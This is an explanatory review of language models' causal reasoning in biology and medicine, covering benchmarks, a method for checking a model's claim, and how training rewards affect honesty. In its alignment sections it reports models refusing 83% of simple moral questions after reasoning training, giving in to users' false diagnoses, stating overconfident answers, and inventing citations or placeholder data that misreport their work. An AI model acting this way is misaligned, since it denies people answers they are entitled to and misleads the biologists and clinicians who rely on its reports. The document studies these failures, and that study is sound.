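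The model agreed with the experts over 80% of the time on questions such as whether the problem returned when the patient took the drug again, or whether it appeared with a placebo. Reports seldom contain this information, so the correct answer is usually that it is unavailable. Agreement was only 53–64% on whether the timing fits, whether something else could have caused the problem, and whether objective evidence confirms it. These questions matter most for causation because assessors use them to detect reverse causation, confounding or an event that never happened. When a report was incomplete, the experts often answered "unknown", but the models tended to give a definite answer.

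Heckmann and colleagues point out that general-purpose models had reached only 34% agreement in an earlier study. That study used different cases and prompts, so the difference may have little to do with biomedical training. Changing the assessment method alone, by switching to a checklist from the World Health Organization, lowered the best model's agreement from 63% to 23%. All three biomedical models were also very small by current standards. The results show that biomedical training can leave the hardest causal questions unsolved, but not that it is useless.

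### When different models agree

Users often ask a second model to confirm the first one's answer. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time (0.81 ÷ 0.82). If half of each model's mistakes are shared, the figure is 94.4%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 90%, the same as for one model alone.

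*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) found some evidence of shared mistakes. It tested five models from different developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish. The models made only 23 mistakes in 1,000 answers. On each of the five questions with more than one mistake, all the wrong answers were the same.

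Two of those questions each got five wrong answers. One was which human chromosome is the smallest. The models that got it wrong answered chromosome 22, which is also the answer in older textbooks, but chromosome 21 is smaller. The other was the probability that a woman carries a mutation for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Her mother is a carrier, so the initial probability is 1/2, but the woman has three healthy sons. If she were a carrier, each son would have a 1/2 chance of being healthy, so the probability that all three are healthy would be 1/8. The updated probability that she is a carrier is (1/2 × 1/8) ÷ (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1), or 1/9.

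Each model answered each question only twice, so five identical mistakes must come from at least three models. If each model picked one of the three wrong options at random, three models would all pick the same one in 1 of 9 cases, and this would happen on both questions in 1 of 81. But the wrong options are not equally likely, because a well-written question includes one that follows from a common misunderstanding. Models could therefore make the same mistake without having learned it from the same text. The other three questions had only two mistakes each, which could have come from one model answering in both languages.

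The evidence is thin, and the researchers call it exploratory, but it shows that several leading models can agree on a wrong answer. The likely reasons apply to causal questions too. For example, an outdated claim about a gene may appear in every model's training text. Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it means at least one answer is wrong.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a model tells a biologist that silencing AARS lowers ATAD2B in liver cells. AARS encodes an enzyme that cells need to build proteins. The biologist can check the claim in five steps:

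1. **State the context.** "Liver cells" could mean HepG2 cells or healthy cells from a donor, and "lowers" could mean any amount. A testable version is that reducing AARS by at least 80% in HepG2 cells lowers ATAD2B's RNA by at least 30% within a week, compared with cells that carry a control guide. This is a claim about the total effect, not a direct one.
2. **Ask for the intervention.** The biologist asks which experiment changed AARS and measured ATAD2B, and in which cells. The prompt should allow the answer that no such experiment is known, and should not reveal which direction the biologist expects. If the model can offer only a correlation or a plausible pathway, the claim is still a hypothesis.
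3. **Open the source.** The biologist checks that the paper exists, that the researchers silenced AARS rather than ATAD2B, and that ATAD2B fell. It is also worth checking how completely they silenced AARS and whether a second guide had the same effect. A summary by another model is no substitute, but the original data may be available, since PerturbQA draws on a screen of HepG2 cells.
4. **Look for contrary results.** Papers seldom mention genes that did not change, so the biologist searches the full data tables from this and other cell lines. Some of the Naranjo questions are useful here as well. Does ATAD2B recover when AARS does? Does it fall further when AARS falls further? Could something else explain the change, such as a guide that also silences a neighbouring gene?
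5. **Choose the experiment that could refute the claim.** The biologist silences AARS in HepG2 cells with two different guides and measures ATAD2B before many cells die, because the survivors may be those in which the silencing was weak.

The biologist should decide in advance what result would count against the claim. Suppose the claim starts with a 60% probability of being true. If it is true, the experiment will miss the predicted fall 10% of the time, and if it is false, the experiment will correctly show no fall 95% of the time. A result with no fall would then lower the probability to 14% (0.06 ÷ 0.44), while a fall would raise it to 96% (0.54 ÷ 0.56).

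If ATAD2B falls, two more tests would help explain why. The biologist can add a copy of AARS that the guides can't silence. If ATAD2B stays low, the guides probably affected something other than AARS. The biologist can also silence a different enzyme that does a similar job. If ATAD2B falls just as much, the original claim is true, but the fall is probably part of the cell's general response to a shortage of new proteins, and a drug aimed at AARS would be a poor way to control ATAD2B.

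## Why does this matter for alignment?

To fix a model that makes a false claim about AARS, a developer needs to know why it got the claim wrong, because missing knowledge and bad incentives need different fixes. Alignment here means that a system pursues what its users intend, which includes reporting honestly what it knows. A model that guesses wrong about ATAD2B because it has no useful information lacks skill, but one that confidently states an answer it has good reason to doubt is misaligned, whether or not the answer counts as a lie.

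Some causal errors in biology may come from a lack of skill, in which case better models will stop making them. The rise in GeneBench-Pro pass rates from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol supports this view. Another view is that the errors arise because training rewards what graders can check. Graders can check whether a gene's activity rose and whether an explanation reads well, but they can seldom check whether the cell works as the explanation claims. Models' explanations may therefore become more plausible faster than they become more accurate.

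Answers, mechanisms and stated confidence should improve together if models only lack skill. If incentives are the problem, whatever the reward measures should improve while the rest lags or gets worse. Biology offers examples of both patterns. Without paths in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on PertReasonQA at predicting outcomes and at naming the reference links. OwkinZero, whose reward did not score its reasoning, became much more accurate, but its reasoning traces matched its answers less often.

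*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found the second pattern outside biology by comparing open models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. Scores on a set of mathematics problems rose from 49.8% to 70.8%. But in one group of models, accuracy on simple moral judgements fell from 59.1% to 25.7%, largely because the models now refused to answer 83% of the questions.

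### What a reward for the label reinforces

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how developers train general-purpose models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training on pairs of its own answers, with the answer people preferred marked in each pair. In the last stage, a program checks the result of each attempt and gives the model an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer.

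Suppose a model writes 100 traces about whether silencing one gene changes another. Of these, 60 end in the right label, and 20 of the 60 also give the right mechanism. With a reward of 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. After the adjustment described for rBio, each trace with the right label scores +0.82 and each trace with the wrong label scores −1.22. Training therefore reinforces the 40 traces with a right label and a wrong mechanism as strongly as the 20 that get both right.

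If training continued until every label was right, and the two kinds of rewarded trace stayed in the same proportion, 33 of 100 traces would give the right mechanism and 67 a wrong one. True explanations would have become more common, but false explanations of correct answers would have increased by twice as much, and a user would see only that accuracy had risen from 60% to 100%.

Training on varied questions should gradually favour true mechanisms over false ones, because a true mechanism should give the right label on more new questions. This is the best argument for expecting skill and honesty to improve together. The argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions, where a false mechanism often gives the right label by chance, and weaker still if a shortcut such as "this gene usually responds" predicts most labels.

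### Rewards for individual steps

A step reward, also called a process reward, grades each step of the trace. How much it helps depends on how well the grader tells true mechanisms from false ones. Suppose a trace earns a reward only if its label is right and the grader accepts its mechanism. In the example, 20 traces with correct labels have true mechanisms and 40 have false ones. A grader that accepts 90% of the true mechanisms and 20% of the false ones would reward 18 sound traces and 8 unsound ones, so 69% of the rewarded traces would be sound. If the grader instead accepted 80% of the false mechanisms because they read well, it would reward 32 unsound traces, and only 36% would be sound, barely more than the 33% from rewarding labels alone.

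*DC-W2S*, the March 2026 paper on training a step grader from cheap labels, comes from researchers at Genentech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Their method combines several weak judges:

1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 351,000 traces for PerturbQA's training questions, with more than 4.2 million steps in all.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled each step correct or incorrect under three different prompts. Three smaller models also continued the trace from that step eight times each, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer decided their label.
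3. A majority vote gave each step its final label.
4. The researchers scored how far the judges agreed about each step, as 1 minus the variance of their labels. The score is 1 if all agree and 0.75 if they split evenly. They also averaged this score over the 20 most similar steps, because a label is more credible if the judges agree about similar steps too.
5. They sorted the steps into four groups, by whether each of the two scores was high or low, and selected traces so that the groups were about equally represented. Choosing only the steps with full agreement would have left mostly easy ones.

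The trained grader then picks the best of eight traces for each new question. The table gives the average F1 over PerturbQA's two prediction tasks and four cell lines.

| How the answer is chosen | F1 |
|---|---|
| One trace, no choice | 55.1 |
| Most common answer | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-32B as grader | 50.7 |
| Best earlier step grader | 58.6 |
| New grader, trained on all traces | 68.5 |

The trained grader did far better than the model that supplied many of its labels. Selecting the data mainly saved effort. On RPE1 cells, which the researchers left out of the grader's training, 100,000 selected traces gave an F1 of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for all 351,000.

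These scores don't show that the grader prefers true mechanisms. The judges saw the correct final answer while labelling, and the continuation check counted a step as correct if continuations from it tended to reach that answer. A false step that led to the right label could therefore pass both checks. No expert checked the steps, and the researchers measured success by final labels.

One result suggests that the grader learned to recognize likely answers. In predicting whether a gene changes in RPE1 cells, traces written from the question alone had an F1 of 19.7, and traces written with retrieved evidence had 37.5. When the grader selected one of eight traces, the scores were 53.2 and 53.1. If it were selecting for good reasoning, the traces written with evidence should have stayed ahead, as they did in predicting the direction of change (75.0 to 51.9). The grader scores the final answer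 as the last step, so it could do well on the first task by judging only that answer. Giving it traces with correct answers but deliberately corrupted mechanisms would test this.

### Slow feedback

Developers can rely on automatic checks in mathematics and programming because, as *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) points out, proof checkers and compilers return results in seconds. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) says that such checks let programs generate and score huge numbers of candidates, which has improved results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so agents have to learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback.

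Training that needs 1,000 rounds of feedback, each building on the last, takes about 17 minutes if a round takes one second, but about 115 years if each round requires a six-week experiment. Laboratories can run experiments in parallel. Developers can also replace some experiments with a simulator, as rBio's did, but the model then learns the simulator's mistakes too.

The speed of experiments is only part of the difficulty of checking a model's causal reasoning in biology. A single Perturb-seq screen measures millions of gene pairs, so labels are plentiful, but checked mechanisms are scarce because each one needs further experiments of its own. A formal proof checker verifies every step as well as the conclusion. It is much harder in biology to detect when a model has the right label but the wrong mechanism.

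A negative result is also less conclusive than a failed proof check, because the silencing may have been incomplete. If an experiment that misses a fifth of real effects were used as a reward, it would penalize a fifth of the true claims.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found nine systems that complete the whole cycle from hypothesis to test and back. External physical experiments had validated only one of them, a system for designing materials that predates language models. When another language model judges a proposed mechanism, a false one can be accepted if it convinces a model with similar training.

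### Preference training and calibration

False mechanisms would be less of a problem for biologists if models were less confident about them. Several studies suggest that the later stages of training make models' confidence less reliable. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after these stages. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 6 points to 19, and to 22 in the usual chat format. The models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's.

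That comparison lumps the later stages together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) separated them in one family of models. It measured confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the most common answer came up. The base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the preference-trained version, which was clearly miscalibrated.

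Their explanation is that learning to predict text penalizes miscalibration. A base model that puts 70% probability on answers that are right 60% of the time would predict the text better by lowering that probability, so training pushes it to do so. Preference training has no such correction, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that it even pushes models toward overconfidence, because people comparing two answers often choose the confident one over a hedged but more accurate one.

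Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used 22,267 factual questions to track a version of Llama 3.1 8B through all four stages. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| After which stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
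|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Rewards from a program | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Every stage made confident mistakes more common, so preference training isn't the only cause. The threshold is also looser than it looks, because an answer of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.86. Two of the paper's tables also conflict, with one showing that training lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy and the other showing that it raised accuracy on both sets of questions. The study is best read as support for the other two.

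Benchmark scoring adds to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points more on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.4, and a model that maximized its score would say "I don't know" instead.

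Ibis0 became much better calibrated when its reward was the Brier score, so poor calibration is not inevitable. Overconfidence from preference training also does not explain every failure in biology, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 assigned probabilities that were too low to real effects on EDB-Bio.

### When the user is wrong

Preference training could also teach a model to agree with its users, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,391 medical cases. A model read the symptoms and ranked its five most likely diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis three times without adding any symptoms.

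The nine models tested made the patient's false belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief resembled the correct diagnosis. In those harder cases, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When patients claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, Sonnet 5 never accepted the claim, Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma 3 27B accepted it in 50.0%. A version of Gemma with medical training accepted it in 26.2%.

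Part of this is a reaction to being doubted. Patients who disagreed without naming a disease caused the leading diagnosis to change more often than most of those who named one. Luna dropped its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the harder conversations, usually for one the patient hadn't suggested. Some of those first diagnoses were probably wrong, since many of the cases are difficult, but the patient had given no new reason to abandon them.

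*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates with five open models and 500 medical questions. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in 7.0% of the time, ranging from 0.4% to 14.1% by model. They gave in more often to a user who claimed to be a physician (9.0%) than to a layperson (5.1%). Models may likewise be less likely to correct a biologist who mentions their expertise. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the overall rate only slightly, from 7.8% to 6.3%.

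Including several fake sources in the first question raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%, but including them after the model had answered lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%. The later drop apparently occurred because the model examined the sources more closely.

### Error, flattery or deception?

Suppose silencing AARS doesn't affect ATAD2B, but a model tells a biologist that it does. If the model would give anyone the same answer, this is an error. If it answers correctly when asked neutrally but agrees with a biologist who expects an effect, this looks like flattery. It is deception only if the model has the correct answer available and gives the false one to mislead the biologist.

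Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models accept false claims in order to please the user. They took general-knowledge questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a claim that a wrong option was right. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. A model trying to please the user should give in less when the user can't see the answer, but the false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

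The models also followed false claims from a credible outside source more often than false claims from the user. When the user and the source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer. Much of what looks like flattery is therefore a tendency to put too much weight on claims in the prompt. Training on human approval may still have created that tendency, because a habit of agreeing that was learned by pleasing people can persist when there is no one to please.

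A model that adopts fewer of its users' suggestions isn't necessarily more reliable, which makes undue deference to users harder to fix. On a mix of true and false suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. A biologist with a surprising but correct new result would have trouble convincing Opus 5.

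Across biology and medicine, the evidence shows many errors and a fair amount of undue deference. It doesn't show deception, but none of these experiments was designed to detect it. Invented citations and placeholder data come closest to deception because they misreport what the model read or did, but a model can produce them without intending to mislead the user. They are still alignment failures as defined here, because the model didn't give the user the honest report they asked for.

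### Who writes the tests

Companies that sell AI models or agents wrote many of the most demanding biology tests of 2026. On GeneBench-Pro, LifeSciBench and EDB-Bio, the highest-scoring model came from the company that wrote the test, though a Google model scored highest on Edison Scientific's BixBench3.

A developer can favour its own model without meaning to when it corrects a benchmark. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 problems, but faulty answer keys mark ten of each model's correct answers wrong, on different problems, so both score 40. A's developer looks into A's failures and corrects the ten keys that lowered A's score. A now scores 50, while B still scores 40.

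The choice of questions can also make the problem look rare or common. Ping and colleagues found that the rate of giving in varied more between questions than between models. When the user challenged an earlier answer, the odds of giving in were about 16 times as high for a question that strongly invited agreement as for an average question, and 5.6 times as high for a model strongly prone to giving in as for an average model. Their study also shows how hard it is to keep the grader independent of the models being tested. GPT-OSS-120B graded all the responses, was one of the five models tested, and had the lowest rate of giving in when challenged. Its grades agreed well with those of human raters, so the bias may be small, but an outside grader would have removed the doubt.

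Developers also decide what to leave out of their technical reports. Kini and colleagues looked at the reports for eight models or groups of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. By their count, five covered safety, and none covered robustness to unfamiliar questions.

An independent test of causal reasoning in biology would need an organization with no model to sell, enough money for new experiments, and the freedom to publish results that a developer dislikes. It would collect each model's predictions, probabilities and mechanisms before running the experiments, so that the answers could not have been available to any model. It would give all models the same tools and number of attempts, and report simple baselines and separate scores for each gene. Running a model on its developer's servers exposes the questions to that developer, so the organization would also need either a binding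 promise that nobody will train on them or new questions for each test.

The test also has to be large, because reliably telling a pass rate of 32% from one of 37% takes about 1,400 questions per model with one attempt each, though fewer if both models answer the same questions. One screen supplies thousands of labels, so a test of that size is affordable. Testing mechanisms would cost far more per question, so the organization might choose a few dozen questions on which the models' answers differ, block the step given in each answer, and see which prediction holds.
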